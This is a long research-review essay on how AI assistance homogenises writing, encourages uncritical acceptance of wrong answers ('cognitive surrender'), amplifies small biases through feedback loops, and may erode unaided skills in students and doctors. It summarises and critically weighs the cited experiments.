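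The Indian and American texts became more alike with AI, as their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. To see which group's writing had shifted more, the researchers compared AI-assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other. AI brought the Indian texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to the Americans' unassisted writing, and the American texts 0.12 closer to the Indians'.

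The assistant always suggested Christmas as the first festival and pizza or sushi as the first food. Most Indian participants still chose their own subjects, but the details in their writing changed. Writing without AI, one person described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, and another described cooking Malabar-style biryani with nutmeg. The AI-assisted texts shown alongside these mention family gatherings and "rich flavors and spices".

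The writing also became more alike in ways beyond the choice of subjects. Software that guessed a writer's country from the email to the boss was right 82.9% of the time when the email was written without AI and 60% when it was written with AI. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain this, because errors fell by similar amounts in both countries.

The evidence is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. Only 24 of the Indian participants wrote without AI. The similarity analysis paired every Indian text with every American text on the same subject, separately for writing with and without AI. It treated these 6,960 pairs as independent, even though each person's writing appeared in many of them. The effects on people's choices were also small. Three Indian participants who used AI named sushi as their favourite food, and none of those who wrote without it did, but Christmas was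 almost equally popular in both groups.

### Better stories, less variety

The best-known experiment on creativity used GPT-4, a leading model at the time. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some wrote alone, some could get one story idea from the model, and others could get up to five.

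Readers found the stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable when the writers had access to AI ideas, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But these stories were more similar to each other than the ones people wrote without AI. Writers who wanted their story to be as good as possible had good reason to use the AI, even though a magazine full of such stories would be duller.

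The two researchers and their colleagues later found the same pattern in caption contests and collaborative storytelling, they write in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*. Another team reanalysed earlier experiments in which people did creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that the people who used ChatGPT gave answers that overlapped more, often in very similar words, even though they had worked separately.

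These studies measured what people produced with AI. A preregistered experiment with 61 college students also measured what they produced afterward without it. Some of the students used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days, and their ideas grew more alike. The similarity persisted when the researchers tested the students without ChatGPT on the seventh day and again after 30 days.

This is the most direct evidence that AI can make people's unassisted ideas more alike. The students may have remembered some of ChatGPT's suggestions, or learned an approach to the tasks that led them to similar answers. The sample was small, and it would take a longer study to find out whether the effect fades as people move on to other subjects.

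### Can texts keep their meaning and still become more alike?

Sourati and colleagues report that AI rewriting preserved the core meaning of the texts, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues found that it could change a student's argument. Both can be right, because a rewritten text can score as very similar to the original overall even when one important claim has changed.

Sourati and colleagues compared each original text with its AI version using embeddings, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also checked 20 pairs of Reddit stories and rated them 2.97 out of 3 on average, where 3 means the versions differed only in minor ways. Some of the team's instructions told the models not to change the meaning.

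A change that looks small in one text can have a clear effect on a group. Suppose three parents' comments score 20, 50 and 80 on a scale of opposition to the tests, and an assistant moves each score a tenth of the way towards the average, to 23, 50 and 77. The parents probably wouldn't notice, but the variance has fallen by 19%.

People's vocabulary can also become more varied while their ideas become less so. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used a greater variety of words but a narrower range of ideas. Other changes in college admissions may have affected the essays, and the comparison doesn't separate AI-written statements from those that applicants wrote themselves. Similarly, the Indian participants in the study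 by Agarwal and colleagues used a more varied vocabulary with AI, even as their writing moved closer to the Americans'. Researchers who measured only vocabulary could therefore conclude that AI had increased variety.

### Backlash

People can also react against AI's style. Use of "delve" in the podcasts peaked around mid-2024. By the last six months of the data, it was 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample.

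People began to mock the word as a sign of AI writing at about the same time as OpenAI's newer models began to use it less. Less exposure could explain a return to normal, but a fall below normal suggests that people were avoiding the word. Other favourites, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common than expected, perhaps because they have attracted less attention.

Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, studies this avoidance as a separate way language models could change language. Dropping a word for fear of sounding like a chatbot may preserve some differences between human and AI writing, but AI is still affecting how people write. Yakura and colleagues add that words like "delve" could come to suggest low skill or careless use of AI, which could be unfair to Rosa, who may have learned such words from a textbook.

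### Asking for variety

Users can ask a model for a different style or tell it to write as a particular kind of person. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani cite evidence that broad descriptions of a character, combined with changes in length, can increase the variety of a model's words. But they also report that even with such instructions, AI texts are still more uniform than human ones and can be caricatures. For example, when researchers asked one model for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, its answer began with a mention of being unable to see the border.

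Developers can also train a model on several good answers to the same question, or give rare good answers extra weight during training. Sourati and colleagues consider these methods promising but question whether the resulting variety reflects real differences between people.

Variety may be easier to preserve if writers first give the assistant their own material. In the Indian and American study, the assistant initially made Western suggestions but switched to Indian ones once the text had an Indian context. If Rosa first writes down what happened to her own child, the assistant can work from details that no other parent has supplied.

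### Earlier technologies

Technologies before AI also made language more uniform. Schools and books spread standard forms long before computers, and autocomplete has increased people's use of the 1,000 most common words, according to the essay on Schneier's site. Research summaries were also becoming steadily less varied before ChatGPT, which shows that other factors contributed.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani argue that language models differ from schools and books because people had to absorb and adapt what schools and books taught them, whereas a model can supply the finished reasoning and wording. This is plausible for someone who pastes in a complete draft, but less convincing for someone who argues with a chatbot and rewrites its answer. A handful of models also serve hundreds of millions of people, and later models may learn from the text those people publish.

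Some standardisation is useful. The three researchers point out that a shared form of language makes communication easier and can reduce prejudice against people whose speech or writing is non-standard. Uniform writing can also protect people's privacy by hiding clues to their age or background.

Someone at risk of Alzheimer's disease may start to repeat themselves, misspell words or leave out small ones such as "the" and "is". An assistant that corrected every email could hide these early signs from a relative or doctor.

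## What happens to reasoning when an AI supplies the answer?

Before writing her comment, Helen asked a chatbot what research had found about yearly testing. She could have compared its summary with other sources or adopted it as her own view. In experiments, people who consult an AI often accept its answer even when it is wrong, and they feel more confident than people who work alone.

### Fast, slow and artificial

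Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In these dual-process accounts, an intuitive answer usually comes first, and people turn to System 2 when something seems uncertain or inconsistent.

Suppose a sandwich and a drink cost £5.50 together, and the sandwich costs £5 more than the drink. The drink costs 25p. The answer that comes to mind is 50p, but then the sandwich would cost £5.50 and the total would be £6. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions like this, each with a tempting wrong answer that people have to notice and reject.

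Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that two systems of thinking are no longer enough, because both are inside the person's head. They add a System 3, which is reasoning done by software that people can consult while they think. They distinguish two ways of using it.

Cognitive offloading means handing a defined mental task to a tool while keeping charge of the reasoning. For example, Helen might decide that lost teaching time mattered most, then ask the chatbot to calculate what share of the school year the tests take up. Cognitive surrender is the researchers' term for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny, as Helen would if she asked whether the tests were worthwhile and took the reply as her opinion. The theory also includes mixed cases, such as when an AI's answer contradicts someone's hunch and makes them think harder.

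### An assistant with planted errors

Shaw and Nave tested these ideas in three preregistered experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers. Each person tried seven reworded questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Most had a chatbot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, that they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

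In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot.

| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

Accuracy was about 25 percentage points above the baseline when the AI was right and about 15 points below it (14.3 before rounding) when the AI was wrong. Both averages include the many questions on which people never opened the chat.

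People with the AI rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident. Participants who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its mistakes, and those who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

### How often people followed the wrong answers

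A much-repeated figure from this research is that people accept wrong AI answers 80% of the time, as Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reported. The figure in the paper is 79.8%, and it covers only the cases in which someone had opened the chat. In the first experiment, people did so on 52.8% of the questions where the AI was wrong. As a share of all those questions, the rate is:

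0.528 × 0.798 ≈ 0.42, or 42%

Across all three experiments, people followed the AI's answer in 73.2% of the cases where they had opened the chat and the AI was wrong. In 19.7% of these cases they rejected its answer and got the question right, and in the remaining 7.1% they rejected it but still got the question wrong.

These rates also overstate how often the AI changed someone's answer, because some of the people who gave its wrong answer would have given it anyway. The planted error was the one that intuition suggests, and people without the AI got 54% of the questions wrong.

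A rough estimate can separate the two. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points across all questions where the AI was wrong. If the AI affected only the people who opened the chat, their accuracy must have fallen by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. So for every 100 times someone opened the chat and met a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 times. They gave only about 27 fewer correct answers than they would have without the AI, though that is still a large effect given that they were free to ignore it.

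### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. Everyone had the chatbot except on one randomly placed question, which served as the baseline. The time limit reduced accuracy on that question from 46.9% to 32.6%.

The paper's abstract describes accurate AI as a buffer against the harm of time pressure. When the AI was correct, people who used the chat at least twice got 71.3% of questions right under the time limit, far more than people without AI. But they had chosen to use it often. In the combined data, a correct AI raised scores under the time limit, but the limit still lowered scores by 13.5 points, the same drop as without AI.

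The third experiment gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. After opening the chat, they rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become more suspicious of AI. They had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance. Even so, they followed more than half of the wrong answers.

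Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell from their results which one helped. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback separately. Their participants discussed five difficult questions with an AI, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others.

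When people got feedback after each question, they came to trust the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unhelpful AI persuaded them 48% of the time, and the helpful one did no better. Errors were hard to spot because the questions were difficult. An earlier group of students had averaged 47% correct, about the same as guessing between the two possible answers.

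Helen gets no feedback on the chatbot's summary either.

### When an imperfect AI still helps

The first experiment also gives a way to estimate how accurate an AI has to be before access to it improves people's answers. If p is the share of questions on which the AI is right, then:

change in accuracy = 25p − 15(1 − p) = 40p − 15

Average accuracy stays the same when the AI is right 37.5% of the time (15 ÷ 40), or about 36% with the unrounded figures. An AI that was right 30% of the time would lower it by 3 points, and one that was right 90% of the time would raise it by 21.

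The threshold depends on how well people do alone. In general:

break-even = (accuracy alone − accuracy with wrong AI) ÷ (accuracy with right AI − accuracy with wrong AI)

In the third experiment's control group, this threshold is (42.4 − 30.7) ÷ (68.5 − 30.7), or 31%. For the people who received money and feedback, it is (64.2 − 45.5) ÷ (81.0 − 45.5), or 53%. People did much better without AI when they had a reason to try, so the AI had to be right more often to help. Both thresholds are approximate because each person answered only one question without AI.

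A system that gets most questions right is above all these thresholds, so relying on it makes sense. Shaw and Nave write that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Someone who checked every answer from a very accurate AI would spend a lot of time finding a few mistakes, and might reject some correct answers.

But even when AI raises average accuracy, people may not notice the errors that remain. Suppose 1,000 people each answer one question with an AI that is right 95% of the time, and behave as participants did in the first experiment. They would make about 310 mistakes, compared with 542 without AI. The AI would be wrong on 50 questions, and people would adopt its answer on about 21 of them. Their confidence would be a poor guide to which 21 answers were wrong, because participants in the third experiment were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

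The errors could also be harder for a group to catch. If the chatbot misreports a study about testing, every parent who asks about that study may get the same mistake, and comparing answers would only make them more confident in it. Parents who had searched separately would be more likely to disagree, which would give them a reason to check.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. One wrong answer about a child's medicine could do more harm than many correct answers about homework do good. And the calculation assumes that people use a very accurate AI the same way they use one that is wrong half the time, although they might check the accurate one less.

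### Saying "I don't know"

People in these experiments had to give an answer, but in ordinary life they can say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to do so.

The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong.

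In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people who could ask an AI declined 6% of the time. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, as it might in a search engine, and participants who weren't paid for accuracy declined 1% of the time.

Across the experiments that did not pay participants for accuracy, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The people with AI must therefore have missed some questions they would have got right alone. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

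Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under these rules, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. When the researchers repeated the rules before every question, the results were:

| | Right | Declined | Wrong | Average result per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 27% | 41% | 32% | Loss of 0.5 cents |
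| AI available | 16% | 8% | 76% | Loss of 6 cents |

The last two columns are calculated from the reported averages. The payments led people with access to the AI to ask it less often, answer more accurately, and decline to answer more often (8% of the time instead of 2%).

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI was nearly always wrong, their results cannot reflect sensible delegation. This goes too far, because the participants did not know the AI was wrong. Someone whose usual chatbot is right about most things can reasonably stop saying "I don't know" once it has answered. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large with an AI that is usually right. Newer models they tried, including GPT-5.5, failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

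The results do show that people gave the AI's answers far more credit than they deserved. On a question like Helen's, where the research may be mixed, a fluent summary could similarly make the matter seem settled when nobody knows the answer.

### How small biases can grow

So far, people have responded to an AI's answer after seeing it. An AI can also affect the judgements they make before they see its answer, as Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed in a series of experiments with 1,401 people. The main one had three steps:

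1. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these judgements. It chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.
3. Fifty new people judged each set, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. Their first answers, before they saw the model's, went from about 51% "more sad" in the first round with the AI to 61% in the last.

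The model exaggerated the bias because the human judgements were inconsistent. If labels are random but 53% of them are "sad", a model that always answers "sad" will match 53% of the labels, while one that answers "sad" at random 53% of the time will match only 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2%. Training favours the better match, so a slight tilt in the labels leads the model to give the same answer every time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the model on random labels with this tilt, it always answered "more sad", but its bias stayed at 3 points when they used accurate labels with the same tilt.

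The bias did not grow when people replaced the model in the chain. People in the second step judged 55% of sets "more sad", not significantly more than the first group, and those in the third step did not become more biased over time.

An accurate AI can improve people's judgement in the same way. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they worked with an accurate algorithm. When they worked with one that overestimated by about 25 points, their own estimates rose by about 2 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equal influence from both.

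Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into much larger ones. Their main experiment completed the feedback loop only once, and nobody trained a second model on the judgements of the more biased group, so the claim that the bias would keep growing is a prediction. Developers also train language models on many sources, some of which could correct a bias that comes from one group of people.

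### Is "surrender" anything new?

Researchers studied excessive trust in machines long before chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. In aviation and similar work, people have overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag, and have acted on its incorrect advice. Adopting an error planted in a chatbot's answer looks much like acting on that incorrect advice.

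Shaw and Nave say that automation bias refers to specific errors, whereas surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating. But their main measure of surrender is also a specific error, following a wrong AI answer. They count rejecting the wrong answer and answering correctly as offloading. Someone who thought carefully about the AI's explanation for a wrong answer and found it convincing would therefore count as surrendering. When the AI was right, following its answer looked the same whether or not the person had checked it.

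Ordinary trust in advice could also explain some of the results, although people usually give advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review finding that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. Participants in much of that research gave numerical estimates, which is hard to compare with opening a chat and copying an answer.

Direct comparisons suggest that people often defer to AI more than to other people. Jones and colleagues found that participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The AI may have argued better, but in the experiment with the faces, labeling an answer as an AI's was enough to make a large difference. When another person's answer differed from their own, people switched to it 11% of the time if they knew it came from a person and 32% of the time if the researchers told them it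 came from an AI.

This does not happen in every setting. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to evaluate comments that contained logical fallacies. The fallacies misled readers more when the label said a human had written the comment, with or without AI assistance. The results may differ because the people judging faces were told the AI had been trained for that task, while a comment labelled as AI-written comes with no such recommendation.

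Trusting an adviser more does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants divided a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. They rated ChatGPT more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. Yet they gave the charity an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. ChatGPT and the human advisers suggested similar amounts, and ChatGPT endorsed the participant's own plan in 87% of conversations, so participants may have had little reason to change their plans.

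The biggest change since the older research is the range of tasks people can hand over. An autopilot or a calculator does a defined job, while a chatbot will answer almost any question and give reasons. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that fluent and persuasive language could worsen automation bias. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the idea of surrender to explain why AI might harm learning in ways that calculators did not.

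"Surrender" is a useful name for this wider form of automation bias, but the case for a third system of thought is weaker. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, says System 3 influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but three experiments with one kind of puzzle cannot establish that.

A stronger test would give people the same wrong answer, with the same explanation, from a chatbot, a human expert and a textbook, and record how long they spent checking it. If people checked the chatbot's answer less even when they trusted all three sources equally, trust alone would not explain the difference.

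## Does regular AI use weaken thinking done without it?

At a school meeting, with no chatbot to consult, Helen might argue less well than if she had worked everything out herself, or better, because the chatbot taught her something. The effect of AI use on what a person can do alone is the difference between two scores:

effect = unaided score after working with AI − unaided score after the same work without it

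Nobody can have both scores, so researchers compare randomly assigned groups once the AI is gone.

How well people do with AI can be a misleading measure of how much they have learned. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which about 1,000 high-school students practised maths. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than those who practised without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without it, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning*.

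Self-reported effort doesn't settle the question either, because someone who reports less effort may have stopped thinking or may have moved the effort to another part of the job. Tankelevitch and colleagues ask when people who appear lazy are really reallocating their resources.

### Experiments that take the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the US. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The model already had each solution, so participants could get it just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. They could skip any problem without penalty.

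The second experiment added a short pretest, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. These are the results on the final three problems:

| | Solved, no AI earlier | Solved, AI earlier | Skipped, no AI earlier | Skipped, AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
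| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the skip rates in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass this test by copying answers. This removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining control participants were probably better at fractions to begin with. The second experiment based exclusions on the pretest instead, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6.

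How people used the AI may also matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. The AI can't explain that difference, because neither group had its help. The people who chose not to use it were probably more able or determined, and the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers may have a similar cause. There was no significant difference between these groups on the pretest, but it had only three easy questions.

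Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and more tiring, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. A simpler possibility is that the AI group had less practice. Some people may also have been annoyed at losing the AI, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the effect could have disappeared by the next day.

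Other experiments suggest that the effect can last longer, at least for people who are learning something new. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates showed lasting declines in performance after AI-assisted coursework. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 software developers. Those who used AI to learn an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code) scored 17% lower on a later test without AI, and they hadn't finished significantly faster.

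Some studies have found no harm. In an experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people analysed a problem with or without AI and then answered questions about it alone. Earlier access to AI did not lower anyone's performance, and it modestly helped less-educated participants. The researchers don't call this learning, because the questions came straight afterwards and concerned the same problem. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study by Karny and colleagues that detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit.

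### Tutors that hold back the answer

Bastani and colleagues also tested a GPT-4 tutor designed to guide students through a problem. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, the tutor design largely removed the harm that unrestricted access had caused.

*AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) describes another study, in which undergraduates learned physics from an AI tutor built for particular lessons. They did better on a test immediately afterwards than students in an active-learning class, where students work on problems instead of just listening. AI can therefore improve what people know when they aren't using it, although much of the gain may be due to the lesson design, and an immediate test doesn't measure how much students will remember later.

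Liu and colleagues doubt that tutors like this will solve the problem on their own, because a student who wants the answer can easily get it from an ordinary chatbot.

### Ten years of maths practice

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* used records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, to find out what students do outside experiments. McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns ALEKS, employs four of the paper's five researchers.

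The records don't show who used AI, so the researchers compared two kinds of problem. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but this is much harder with a problem that involves reading and adjusting a graph on the screen. If students were using AI, their time on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release. In simplified form, the model is:

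average log time = topic + quarter + b × (1 for word problems, 0 for graph problems) × (quarters since release)

The topic term allows for differences in difficulty, and the quarter term allows for changes that affected every problem at once. The extra change for word problems is b. Among college students, it equalled a fall of 2.8% per quarter, which over 11 quarters adds up to:

1 − 0.972¹¹ ≈ 0.27, or 27%

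The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5, where children are about ten. Older students do more of their work unsupervised, which may explain the pattern. In a college placement test on the same platform, time on word problems fell by 11.6% when students were unsupervised but did not change when they were supervised, so they had not simply become quicker at word problems.

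In supervised tests that students took after a period of practice, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same 11 quarters (95% confidence interval, 2% to 44%). If 70% of answers had been right before, about 64% would be right afterwards. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

The paper argues that only AI use could have made unsupervised scores rise while supervised scores fell. The rise is good evidence that students used AI during unsupervised tests, but it doesn't show why supervised scores fell. If something else had made students worse at word problems, access to AI would still have raised their unsupervised scores. For example, disrupted schooling during the pandemic might have affected word problems more because they require more reading. The two kinds of problem followed similar trends from mid-2020, when the records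 begin, until ChatGPT's release. That counts against this explanation, but it covers only about two years.

The practice times and the test scores also come from different groups of students, so the data can't show that the students who copied answers were the ones who later did badly. But together with the experiments, the data make it likely that unrestricted AI use has reduced what some students learn.

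### Brain activity during essay writing

In the often-discussed paper *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and recorded their brains' electrical activity through sensors on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The ChatGPT users showed the least engagement by this measure.

A difference between people working with and without AI during a task is not evidence that AI does lasting harm. Someone taking the lift has a lower heart rate than someone climbing the stairs, but this doesn't mean the lift has weakened their heart.

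A fourth session, with only 18 people, came closer to testing for a lasting effect. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote alone, and those who had written alone used ChatGPT. The first group's brain activity did not fully return to normal, and the researchers concluded that prolonged use may impair engagement and learning. But the two groups differed in past practice and in the tool they used that day. A clearer test would have compared the former ChatGPT users with people who wrote alone in all four sessions.

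*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) criticises the original study for making too many comparisons with such a small sample, for its EEG analysis and for giving too little detail about its methods. It also points out that one part of the study reports that the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the other group, while the discussion reports the opposite. The original study gives researchers a reason to run a larger experiment, but it can't establish that ChatGPT weakens the brain.

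### What surveys can show

Michael Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people and found that heavier users of AI tools scored much lower on a scale of critical thinking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that participants assessed themselves on this scale. Gerlich's analysis linked the lower scores to cognitive offloading, but a one-time survey cannot show whether the heavier AI use or the lower scores came first. People who dislike working through problems may use AI more.

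Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) asked knowledge workers about tasks they had done with AI. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The workers also said they put more of their effort into checking and integrating its output. These answers are evidence of how people experience their work, but they don't measure what anyone can do without AI.

Self-reports can also be wrong about whether a person used AI at all. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied using it.

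Adding a reasoning test helps only if the sample is large enough. In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people seven short problems. Those who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience tended to score lower (correlation −0.36). With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.68 to +0.07, so there may be no relationship.

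### Doctors who work with AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, treats competence as one of the foundations of human autonomy, because people need to understand their options and make plans to act on their own values. As evidence of skill loss, it cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI dropped by 6% within three months of AI's introduction.

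The underlying study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, or about 21% of the original rate. The numbers of advanced adenomas and cancers found did not fall.

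The AI may not have been the cause. The patients in the two periods differed, and the researchers' adjustments may not have covered every difference. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also questioned whether people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors may instead have changed their habits. One study that Zhou cites found that people's eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something.

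A Norwegian trial tested how well doctors perform colonoscopies after they stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

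| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after the AI. Six of the doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, so their loss may have been temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did no better with the AI than without it, which suggests that they hadn't come to depend on it. But the trial can't rule out a real loss, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

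In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cites only the Polish study as evidence on unaided skill after AI use, and considers it a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. Training with AI may even help unaided skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had learned with computer-aided detection later did better examinations without it, though the study included only six doctors.

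All this research concerns software that spots shapes in images, and evidence on broader clinical judgement is weaker. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who plan radiation treatment for cancer describe losing confidence in their own judgement and worry about how they would cope if their AI system failed for a week. The study didn't test their skills.

### The comparison with calculators

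Older tools also replaced skills. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warns that writing will make people forgetful. Few people today memorise long poems or do long division by hand, and most would not give up books or calculators to get those abilities back. By this argument, the people who got worse at fractions may have lost little, because they will usually have a phone that can do the calculation.

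The colonoscopy results show how a tool can be worth having even if it weakens a skill. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Suppose AI adds 8 points when it is on, and using it costs 6 points when it is off. If s is the share of examinations with AI, then:

change in detection = 8s − 6(1 − s) = 14s − 6

Detection improves overall if the AI is on for more than about 43% of examinations. This is only a rough illustration, because the figures come from different hospitals. If some doctors in the trials had already grown used to AI, part of the 8-point gain could also reflect worse performance without it.

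*Faster Completion, Less Learning* attributes a decline in retention to AI and argues that calculators and search engines caused no such decline, because students using them still had to decide how to solve the problem. That is plausible, but the paper offers no comparable data from when those tools were new.

### Are reasoning and composing skills of that kind?

A person can safely give up a skill if the tool that replaces it is reliable, available when needed, and can be checked without that skill. A calculator usually meets these conditions. A chatbot's summary of research on school testing may not, because Helen would need to reason about evidence to notice that a conclusion didn't follow. If she lost that ability, she would also be less able to tell when to rely on the chatbot.

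Some skills are also needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues argue that students who don't understand fractions will struggle with algebra, even if software can do the fractions for them. Nearly every subject depends on reasoning, so losing it would do more harm than losing long division. But using AI can also require reasoning. A programmer who no longer writes every line still has to decide what the program should do and whether it works.

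Writing involves several skills. Helen would lose little if an assistant formatted a letter or wrote a routine request for leave. But Tankelevitch and colleagues describe writing as one of the processes through which people think and learn. If an assistant writes her explanation of why she opposes the tests, she may never work out her main reason.

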